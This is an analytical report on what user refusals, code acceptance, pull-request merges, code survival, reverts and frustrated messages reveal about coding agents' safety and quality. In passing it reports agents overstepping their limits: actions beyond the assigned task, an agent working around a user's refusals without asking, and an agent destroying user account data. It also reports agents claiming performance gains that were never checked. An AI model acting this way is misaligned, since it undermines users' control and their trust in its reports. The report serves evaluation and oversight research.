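Only about 0.45% of the refusals concern a dangerous action. A reviewer would have to read about 220 refusals to find one.

This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it combines the 13.6% from paid testers with the 3% from ordinary users of Claude Code and assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 prompts were dangerous, the share of refusals that blocked dangerous actions would rise to about 4.5%. At 1 in 1,000, better attention could raise that share to only 3.3%, if users caught all 100 dangerous actions and still refused 3% of prompts overall.

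Refusals are more informative than approvals. A refused action is about 4.5 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one, so refusals could help a team choose what to review. An approved action is dangerous about 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.1% for all actions, so an approval is almost no evidence of safety.

Controlled studies give a very different impression because they include many more bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of the rest.

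| | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions refused | Other actions refused | Refusals that were of bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action needs approval | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 87% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8.3% | 84% |
| The worked example | 0.1% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 0.45% |

If only 0.1% of the actions in the two studies had been bad and people had behaved the same way, the figures in the last column would be about 1% for Yan and 0.5% for Hossain and colleagues. Nearly all of the gap between the studies and the worked example therefore comes from the base rate. A company that tested refusals on mostly risky actions could easily conclude that refusals were reliable labels, then find them nearly useless for spotting danger in its own logs.

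### Refusals that have nothing to do with danger

A user may refuse an action simply because they don't want it, even if it isn't dangerous. If a developer asks for a fix to the login test and the agent proposes to upgrade every package in the project, the developer may refuse because the upgrade has nothing to do with the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task.

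Many people also set limits that apply to every task. In the same survey, 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access, and 23% would never let it delete anything. One interviewee said they would prefer to carry out justified deletions themselves. In such cases, the agent may have correctly identified the next step, and the refusal shows only who the user wanted to carry it out.

Users also refuse harmless commands by mistake. In the scalex.dev game, 45% of players blocked a command that developers often run to delete old build files before a new build. It begins with "rm -rf", as does the command that wipes a disk. Players expected threats, so they probably refused harmless commands more often than they would at work.

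Users and researchers can also disagree about which actions are bad. Yan classed a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but 88% of the participants who decided on every action approved it. Only 21% approved a public post about the user's trip. Most participants apparently didn't mind that the call went beyond the assigned task, so approving it wasn't necessarily a lapse of attention.

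Even when a refusal is justified, its scope is unclear. A user who refuses to let the agent read a password file may object to that one step or to any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. A user with a single objection can end up refusing five times if the agent keeps proposing variations on the idea, but only once if the agent works around the refusal without asking. Counting refusals would make the second agent look better, although it might have done what the user was trying to prevent.

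The design of the prompt also affects the refusal rate. Hossain and colleagues compared the conventional prompt with a version that showed the user's original instructions and explained how earlier steps led to the proposed action. Participants refused 27% of all requests with the conventional prompt and 45% with the fuller one. They refused more unsafe requests, but also more harmless ones (14.2%, up from 8.3%). A company that improved its prompts this way could see refusals rise with no change in the agent.

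A team can still use refusals to find cases worth reading. Anthropic built a test set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The team found candidates in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, then selected the cases that belonged in the set.

### Prompts that users never see

Users can refuse an action only when the agent asks for approval, and many have set it to ask less often. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Experienced users also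 rely more on automatic approval, so their logs contain fewer decisions to study.

A user's permission settings change the refusal rate even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and refuses 3. The user then writes a rule that automatically allows 80 routine commands, all of which they would have approved. They now refuse 3 of the remaining 20 prompts, so their refusal rate rises from 3% to 15%. If they instead switch off every prompt, they refuse nothing, and a log of human decisions doesn't show the three actions they would have stopped.

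Some actions that run without an approval prompt go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A team that studied only refusals would miss all the cases in which the user was never asked.

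The biggest change to the log came on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automatic review (the auto mode described earlier) the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user may still have to decide when Claude asks for permission after a block, or when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A team that compares refusal rates from July and September is therefore comparing people's reactions to different sets of actions. It also has to separate the reviewer's blocks from people's refusals.

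A person's refusal may now be stronger evidence of a bad action, because the remaining prompts are more likely to be for risky actions. If 10% of them were for dangerous actions and users behaved as in the worked example, about 34% of refusals would be of dangerous actions, up from 0.45%. Users who see few prompts may also read each one more carefully. But the 10% is another assumption, and some prompts will appear only because the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked a harmless action.

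Cursor has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that in the mode that is now the default for new users, automatic review asks the user a question at least once in only about 7% of chats. It contrasts this with some business customers who previously saw about 40% of actions blocked. The two figures don't measure the size of the improvement, because one counts chats and the other counts actions, and those customers may have had unusually strict rules. In the roughly 93% of chats where the review never asked the user to decide anything, the lack of a refusal is no evidence that the user would have approved what the agent did.

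## What accepting or rejecting a code change shows

Users can accept or reject code that a tool writes for them, whether it is a completion (a short piece of code that the editor suggests as they type), a diff (the lines an agent proposes to add and remove) or a pull request (a request for a project's maintainers to merge a set of changes). Accepting code is some evidence that the user found it helpful, but weak evidence that it is correct. Rejections are also hard to interpret, because people turn down a lot of code for reasons unrelated to its quality.

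### Acceptance rate and perceived productivity

The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept. The best-known attempt to validate it came from GitHub in early 2022, when Copilot only completed code. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses to the respondents' usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as one about finishing tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score.

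| Measure from the logs | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions accepted | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Suggestions shown per hour | 0.11 |

Acceptance rate correlated most strongly with users' productivity scores, though the researchers had expected measures of whether the code stayed in place to do better. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The scores also measure how productive people felt, and users who already liked Copilot may have both accepted more suggestions and given it higher ratings.

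The acceptance rate also varied with when people coded, even when the model stayed the same. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The time of day itself mattered little, but people accepted fewer suggestions when they coded outside their usual times. Ziegler and colleagues recommend using the acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only test of quality.

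### Acceptance and measured performance

Two years later, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared acceptance with how fast people worked. Its 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some with code completions and some with a chat assistant. The researchers randomly assigned people to the models below.

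| Model | Completions accepted | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds less |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds less |

Participants accepted the fewest completions from CodeLlama-34b, yet they finished tasks faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, though these times combine people who had completions with people who had chat. About half of the CodeLlama-34b completion users who suggested improvements complained that it lacked context, sometimes so much that it wrote in the wrong programming language. Such completions are easy to ignore, so they may lower the acceptance rate a lot without slowing people down much.

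Each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between 5% and 9% (p = 0.19) and CodeLlama-34b's time saving (p = 0.12) could both be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't prove that acceptance ranks models wrongly, but it gives developers little reason to assume the ranking is right.

### Why acceptance differs from correctness

Users often accept code they intend to change. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a rough template can be more useful than a correct but obvious line. In their data, the average user had altered or deleted about a third of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues note that programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's normal colours and formatting, then delete it.

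Users can also accept code without reading it. They can accept a completion with one press of the Tab key, and they can turn on automatic approval for an agent's edits, as they can for its commands.

Timing causes many rejections. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, a completion appeared whenever the participant paused for two seconds, and continuing to type counted as a rejection. Someone who already knew what to write could reject a correct suggestion without looking at it. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a completion they had asked for. They may have asked mostly when they needed help, so timing might not explain the whole difference.

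A developer can also reject a diff that contains correct work. Suppose the agent in the login example fixes the bug correctly but also renames a function that other teams use. A developer who rejects the whole diff because of the new name also rejects the correct fix. If the tool lets the developer accept part of the diff, the log can show that they rejected only the rename.

### How the rate depends on what the tool offers

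A tool can raise its acceptance rate without becoming more useful. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 whole suggestions, which was Copilot's rate in their study. After the change, the tool shows the second half only to users who accepted the first, and those users always accept the second half too. The tool then makes 127 suggestions and users accept 54. The rate rises from 27% to 43%, although users get the same code.

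A tool can also show fewer suggestions. Cursor's Tab model of September 2025, discussed earlier, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified example. During training, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

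0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

Making fewer suggestions probably does not fully explain Cursor's higher accept rate. If the new model had simply dropped 21% of the old suggestions, the accept rate could have risen by at most 27% (1 / 0.79 ≈ 1.27), and only if users would have rejected every dropped suggestion. The remaining suggestions were therefore probably a little better too. But the announcement doesn't give the length of the accepted suggestions, so users may have gotten either more or less code from them.

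That matters because long suggestions are harder to get right. Suppose a tool has 1,000 chances to make a suggestion and every line users accept is useful. The old version always makes a suggestion, while the new one follows the 25% rule.

| | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Useful lines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, single lines | 700 | 280 | 40% | 280 |
| Old version, ten-line blocks | 300 | 60 | 20% | 600 |
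| Old version, total | 1,000 | 340 | 34% | 880 |
| New version, single lines only | 700 | 280 | 40% | 280 |

The acceptance rate rises from 34% to 40% while useful accepted code falls by 68%. But users see 240 fewer unwanted blocks, so some might still prefer the new version. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should make this outcome less likely.

According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. GitHub reports that a newer model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of retained characters by 20%.

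### How often maintainers merge agents' pull requests

A maintainer's decision on a pull request is probably more careful than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, and anyone can study these decisions on public GitHub projects. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Today's agents are much stronger, so the merge rates in this data are out of date, but merge rates are still hard to interpret.

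*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests in that subset. The average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests and had 83% of its own merged. The merge rate was 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for Copilot, or 51% for these four together. Rates also varied by type of task, from 84% for documentation to 55% for performance improvements.

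The same agent can have very different merge rates in different samples. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 59% in the AIDev subset. Their sample excluded pull requests that were still open and included only developers who had also submitted hand-written ones to the same project. Maintainers merged 91.0% of those hand-written pull requests. Comparing the same developers' work in the same projects is fairer than comparing agents across all of GitHub, although developers may give agents different kinds of tasks from the ones they do themselves.

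### Why maintainers close them

Many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 353 rejected pull requests along with their comments and test results. In 35.7%, the agent had visibly failed, for example by breaking tests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Treating every rejection as an agent failure would therefore be correct in 36% of these cases if none of the unexplained ones were failures, and in 69% if all of them were.

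Ehsani and colleagues sorted 562 rejected pull requests by reason for rejection. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated checks. Reviewers found the code itself incorrect in only 19. If a developer has three agents attempt the same fix and merges one, the other two count as rejected duplicates even if all three were correct.

Some pull requests were never meant to be merged. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers had opened 5 of the 92 rejected pull requests in their sample only to run a project's automatic checks. The researchers could find no explanation for the rejection of another 59.

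The mix of reasons differs enough between agents to change how they compare. The table uses counts from Peralta and colleagues for the two agents with the most data.

| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Rejections in which the agent visibly failed | 24% | 48% |
| All pull requests rejected for a visible failure | 11% | 14% |
| The same, if every unexplained rejection was also a failure | 25% | 24% |

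Maintainers rejected about the same share of Devin's and Codex's pull requests because the agent failed, however the unexplained cases are counted. Devin's overall rejection rate is much higher because its pull requests were closed for workflow reasons far more often.

### Whether merged code works

A merged code change is better evidence of quality than an accepted completion, but it is still unreliable. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster and reran some to check the claimed improvement.

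| | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that the researchers could run | 30 | 23 |
| Fixes that delivered the claimed improvement | 18 (60%) | 6 (26%) |

Of the other 12 merged fixes, 3 helped less than claimed and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs its tests didn't cover. The gap between merged and rejected fixes suggests that maintainers' decisions carry some information about quality, but the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The researchers selected only merged fixes that changed a test and only rejected fixes that reported a measurement. They also tested the rejected fixes only in a three-run pilot.

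Maintainers' decisions correlated more closely with the agent's track record in the project than with anything the researchers recorded about the content of the fix. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as that record improved, but fixes that came with tests were accepted no more often. In one typical case, Devin reported cutting a scheduling function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

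Maintainers notice problems that tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined AI-written solutions to SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 of these solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents couldn't respond to comments, as they could in a real project, so some of the rejected work may have needed only small changes.

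### Merging without review

Such careful reading seems to have been uncommon in the AIDev data. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7% of all the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the one that opened them. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' and 2.9% of the people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

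Even when a pull request merges quickly, someone may have read the code. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, a pull request comes from the developer's own account, and the developer may have checked the diff before opening it. If so, the developer accepted the code before the pull request existed, and the merge rate omits any work they rejected at that stage.

Human review of agents' code has since become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the same as for pull requests written by people. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

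Individual reviewers seem to become easier to satisfy. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the typical pull request stayed the same size. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' findings, since more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

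A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval was still linked to the reviewer's experience after accounting for the date, so steady improvement in the agents is unlikely to explain the rise in approval. Reviewers may instead have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those tasks, in which case a higher approval rate would be justified.

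## What it means when accepted code is later changed, deleted or reverted

Users may rewrite an agent's code an hour after accepting it, delete it a month later or revert the whole change. These later edits can be better evidence of the code's quality than the acceptance was, because someone has usually run the code by then. But users also remove good code when their plans change, and they keep bad code that they haven't read. Whether code survives is therefore much better evidence of whether users wanted it than of whether it was correct.

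### Several figures for one change

Suppose the agent in the login example writes 100 lines in total. It replaces 10 of them after a test fails. The developer deletes 20 of the remaining 90, rewrites 5 by hand and commits the other 65. The team changes or deletes 13 of the committed lines over the next two weeks, and another 13 over the following ten weeks.

| Measure | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
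| Survival to commit, out of everything the agent wrote | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| Survival to commit, leaving out the agent's own rewrites | 65 of 90 | 72% |
| Churn: committed lines changed or deleted within two weeks | 13 of 65 | 20% |
| Survival 12 weeks after the commit | 39 of 65 | 60% |
| Reversion: the team undoes the whole change | None | 0% |

After 12 weeks, 61 of the agent's 100 lines are gone, yet 80% of the committed lines lasted at least two weeks. Both figures are accurate, so a survival rate means little unless readers know which lines were counted and over what period. Cursor's Keep Rate also measures survival after a fixed interval, but it starts from the changes the agent proposed.

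The time limit matters most for reverts. If the team had reverted the commit on day 10, churn would be 100%, but a revert on day 20 would have left churn at 20% even though all the code was gone.

### How developers track who wrote a line

All these figures depend on knowing which lines came from the agent. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues start with each file from before the agent changed it and replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compare the old and new versions and tag the new lines as the agent's. They then check which tagged lines appear in the commit. The replay can go wrong if the user and the agent edit the same file at once. The survival results cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to committed code.

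This method counts a line as lost if the user rewords it or moves it to another file. To see how often that happens, Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In 4 it reappeared with few changes, and in another 4 the committed code somewhat resembled it. The error is therefore small for changes made before the commit.

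The error in measuring how much accepted code survives becomes much larger over months or years. Git, the system that stores most projects' history, has a "blame" command that reports which commit last changed each line. If someone renames a variable, blame assigns every line containing it to the new commit, so the original lines appear to have been deleted. Reformatting and moving code cause the same problem unless the developer turns on extra settings.

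Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, estimated how often moved or edited lines are miscounted as deleted, using 32.5 million lines from 120 TypeScript projects. The study did not separate agents' code from people's. A program matched each deleted line with similar lines added in the same commit. It found that 8.3 million apparently deleted lines were still in the code, 1.8 million of them in another file and 6.5 million in edited form. Counting these lines as deleted would add three false deletions for every four real ones. Half of all lines would then seem to disappear within 1.3 years, when the true figure is 3.0 years.

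Another problem is that many projects squash all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. If a developer corrected the agent's code before the merge, the main history no longer shows who wrote which line. Mixed authorship is common. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that the AIDev dataset attributes to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, people made all of them in 6.2%, and both made some in 21.8%. The history of the rest was unclear.

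It is hard to tell whether an agent's rewrite of its own code signals a failure. Replacing a first draft is a normal part of programming, which is a reason to leave the replaced lines out of the survival rate. But Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has objected and asked for a different version, so leaving those lines out can hide some of the clearest failures. If a user tells the agent to replace 50 bad lines, the survival rate doesn't fall, although it would if the user had the same complaint and replaced them by hand.

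### How much agent-written code reaches a commit

In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding the agents' own rewrites. These figures imply that agents replaced up to a tenth of what they wrote and users removed roughly a third. Users mostly removed code by leaving it out of the commit, and rarely rewrote it by hand.

The April release shows the same pattern, with lower survival. The table separates sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, often called vibe coding, from jointly written ones, in which it wrote some but less than 99%. The table excludes sessions in which the user wrote all the committed code.

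| Agent-written code | Jointly written | Vibe coding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit (April) | 38.2% | 59.0% | 44.3% |
| Agent replaced it (April) | 10.1% | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| User rewrote it (April) | 4.8% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| User deleted it (April) | 46.9% | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| Reached the commit (September) | 55.9% | 65.0% | 59.4% |

Baumann and colleagues do not give a cause for the rise in code survival from 44.3% to 59.4%. Vibe coding became more common between the two releases, but this explains little of the rise. Judging from the table, vibe coding accounted for about 29% of agent-written code in April and 38% in September. If survival in each kind of session had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall figure only to about 46%.

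Most of the increase therefore came from higher survival within each kind of session, especially the jointly written ones. Better agents could explain this, but so could new users with easier projects or less time to check the code. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, but it includes the earlier ones, which lower its average. If old and new sessions produced similar amounts of code, about 67% of the code in the new ones reached a commit.

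These figures are probably all too high because SWE-chat is missing failed sessions. If a tenth of all agent-written code came from sessions in which the user threw everything away, and the dataset included none of those sessions, the true September figure would be about 53%.

### Kept code that nobody read

Users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, but that code had more detectable security flaws. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the flaws that appeared only after the commit, in files it had changed.

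| Committed code | Flaws introduced per 1,000 added lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| User wrote everything | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Jointly written | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe coding introduced about three times as many flaws per line as joint work. But a team that judged its agent only by how much of its code survived would conclude that the agent did better work when vibe coding.

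Baumann and colleagues say that code may have survived more often in sessions where the agent wrote everything because users scrutinized it less, or because it better matched what they wanted. These users pushed back about as often as users in other sessions, but people can object to what a program does without reading its code. A user testing a new login page will notice a misplaced button, but probably not that the page passes unchecked text to the database.

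Users chose how to work, so the projects being compared may differ in other ways that affect security. Semgrep can also flag harmless code and miss serious flaws that match none of its patterns.

One rule accounts for 33% of the flaws found. It flags automated build scripts that refer to outside code by a label, because the label's owner could later point it at different code. The risk is real, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the program. Baumann and colleagues don't report how often each rule was triggered in each kind of session, so this rule could account for much of the gap between them.

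Other evidence suggests that some agent-written code gets less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. For pull requests written with AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a few very active contributors. A survival rate calculated over all lines gives those contributors the most weight, so it can look best when a few people merge large amounts of code that nobody else has read.

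### Agents' code and people's code after the merge

If agents' code were worse than people's, maintainers might change it sooner. GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn rose as AI coding assistants spread. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, since worries about code quality help sell its product. The data also end before today's agents existed and cover all code, so they can't show whether the changed lines were written with AI.

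Rahman and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, following each line for at least five months. The pull requests came from 215 open-source projects that had merged work from agents, people or both.

| Author of the pull request | Lines changed within 14 days | Lines changed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code | 8.3% | 24.1% |
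| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| A person | 9.6% | 34.5% |

The last column makes the first row look better than it should, because those pull requests arrived later and had less time to change. Rahman and colleagues therefore also compared code within the same project by how quickly people changed the lines that were still intact. For the four agents in the first row, this rate was 24% lower than for code written by people, mainly because of Copilot and Codex. Devin's code showed no clear difference. These agents' code was thus no more disposable than people's, although the study covers only code that maintainers had merged, from agents that are now out of date.

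The percentages in the table give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain this choice with an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that never change. The reformatting changes 91% of all the lines, but the average share changed per pull request is only 1%. When the researchers gave every line equal weight instead, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

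In other studies, agents' code has lasted longer than people's, about as long, or not as long. To find out how much of this disagreement comes from the methods, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same pull requests in 88 ways. Code from the closely supervised agents changed sooner than people's in almost none of these analyses.

In comparisons across projects that treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner. Only 3 found this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, which is no more than chance would produce.

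Treating each line as independent could also distort a live test of two agents. In Gurov's data, 67.6% of the lines that arrived in one commit and later disappeared did so together, in a single commit. If 1,000 users each decide whether to keep a block of 100 lines, the log contains 100,000 lines but only 1,000 decisions. A team that counted lines instead of decisions would calculate a standard error ten times too small and could easily mistake chance for an improvement.

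### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

Reverts are easier to count than changed lines because developers usually label them. Revert counts can also show whether a team regrets more of its changes as it relies more on AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

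The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly and did not rise for developers who started using AI. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The number of reverts still grew. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. A group of developers that started with 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests (2%) would now have 28 in 1,800 (1.6%), so the share of reverts would fall even though the group had more mistakes to undo.

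Teams can also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. As a rough check, they looked at the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written pull request. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but the researchers did not know whether the fixes touched the same files as the merged pull request.

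A revert also requires someone to notice the problem, and people at the company were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated review covered about 84% of pull requests. If weaker review let through faults that caused visible trouble, reverts should have risen, but faults with no visible effect, such as a security flaw or hard-to-maintain code, would not change the revert rate.

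The study found that, after the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means the pull requests used to undo earlier changes seldom carried the AI label. The figure does not measure how often the company had to undo AI-written code.

### Defects and changed plans

A deletion is evidence of failure only if the code was at fault, and teams delete a lot of code for other reasons. Gurov recorded the first thing that happened to each of about two million lines. A small edit here deletes or rewrites at most 20 lines of a file.

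| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Deleted along with its whole file | 15.3% |
| Deleted in a large edit | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a small edit | 8.2% |
| Rewritten in a small edit | 12.3% |
| Rewritten in a large edit | 5.0% |
| Only reformatted | 2.6% |
| Nothing yet | 46.3% |

About a quarter of the lines disappeared with their file or in a large edit. Such removals usually reflect a decision about a whole feature or part of the program. If a company replaces password logins with another system, it deletes the agent's login fix no matter how good it was. Small edits are more likely to concern the lines themselves.

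The size of an edit is a useful clue, but it can mislead. A large deletion can mean that a team reverted a change because it crashed the product, and many small edits are routine. After setting aside obvious cases such as leftover debugging code, Gurov read 40 of the lines that a statistical model had rated most likely to need a small edit. Developers had revised 22 of them within a year, mostly in minor follow-ups such as renaming a label.

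Code that a user deletes before committing may already have served its purpose. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make code so easy to produce that developers can try several solutions before choosing one. If a user asks for three versions of a 100-line function and keeps the best, only 33% of the agent's code survives, even though the agent did what the user wanted.

Commit messages often give the reason that merged code was later changed. Rahman and colleagues sorted these messages by keyword. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% fixed bugs, compared with 32.5% of those that changed people's code. Another 38.3% improved the code or added features, and 10.6% matched no keyword. A developer who treated every later change as a sign of a defect would be right in roughly 36% to 46% of cases, depending on how many of the unmatched commits fixed bugs. Even that may be too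 high, since a bug fix can alter lines that were not at fault.

Keyword rules are a crude way to find these reasons. When the researchers let keywords match parts of words, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, and the share of changes to agents' code that seemed to concern tests or security rose from 3.9% to 29.7%. In their later study, Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules and language models with human labels. The models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa between 0.69 and 0.72), while the keyword rules agreed with people much less (0.38).

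A company that keeps transcripts can also look at what the user wrote just before the code was deleted, which helps distinguish deletions that could look identical in the project's history. "The login still fails" suggests a defect, while "we don't need this page any more" suggests a change of plan.

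## Repeated requests, corrections and frustrated language

Users can say what was wrong in a message after the agent's turn, but not through a keypress or a deleted line. Developers detect messages from unhappy users by matching word lists, comparing successive requests, or having a language model read the conversation. Using a language model is the most accurate method and the most expensive. None of these methods shows whether a correction means that the agent failed, since people also correct each other when work is going well.

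### Word lists

The detector that needs the least computation searches each message for listed swear words and complaints, without using a language model. Claude Code contains such a list, which became public by accident. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a version that Anthropic released on 30 March 2026 included a file that let outsiders decode more than 512,000 lines of the program's code. Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* quotes PC World's description of a file that looks for curses and other signs of frustration. A developer quoted in Futurism's *Rage Counter* said the listed phrases include "wtf", "ffs" and "this sucks", and that a match logs the message as negative without changing how Claude Code behaves. The leak did not show how well this flag tracks failure.

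Searching logs for a list of frustrated words doesn't show what the user is angry at. A developer who writes "wtf is this compiler complaining about" may be asking for help with code the agent never touched. The search also misses a developer who calmly reports that the login still fails.

Swearing sometimes accompanies a serious failure. Tang and colleagues examined a session in which the agent changed the settings of a service that stored user accounts and destroyed existing user data. The developer swore at the agent repeatedly, including when its next changes would have deleted the accounts again.

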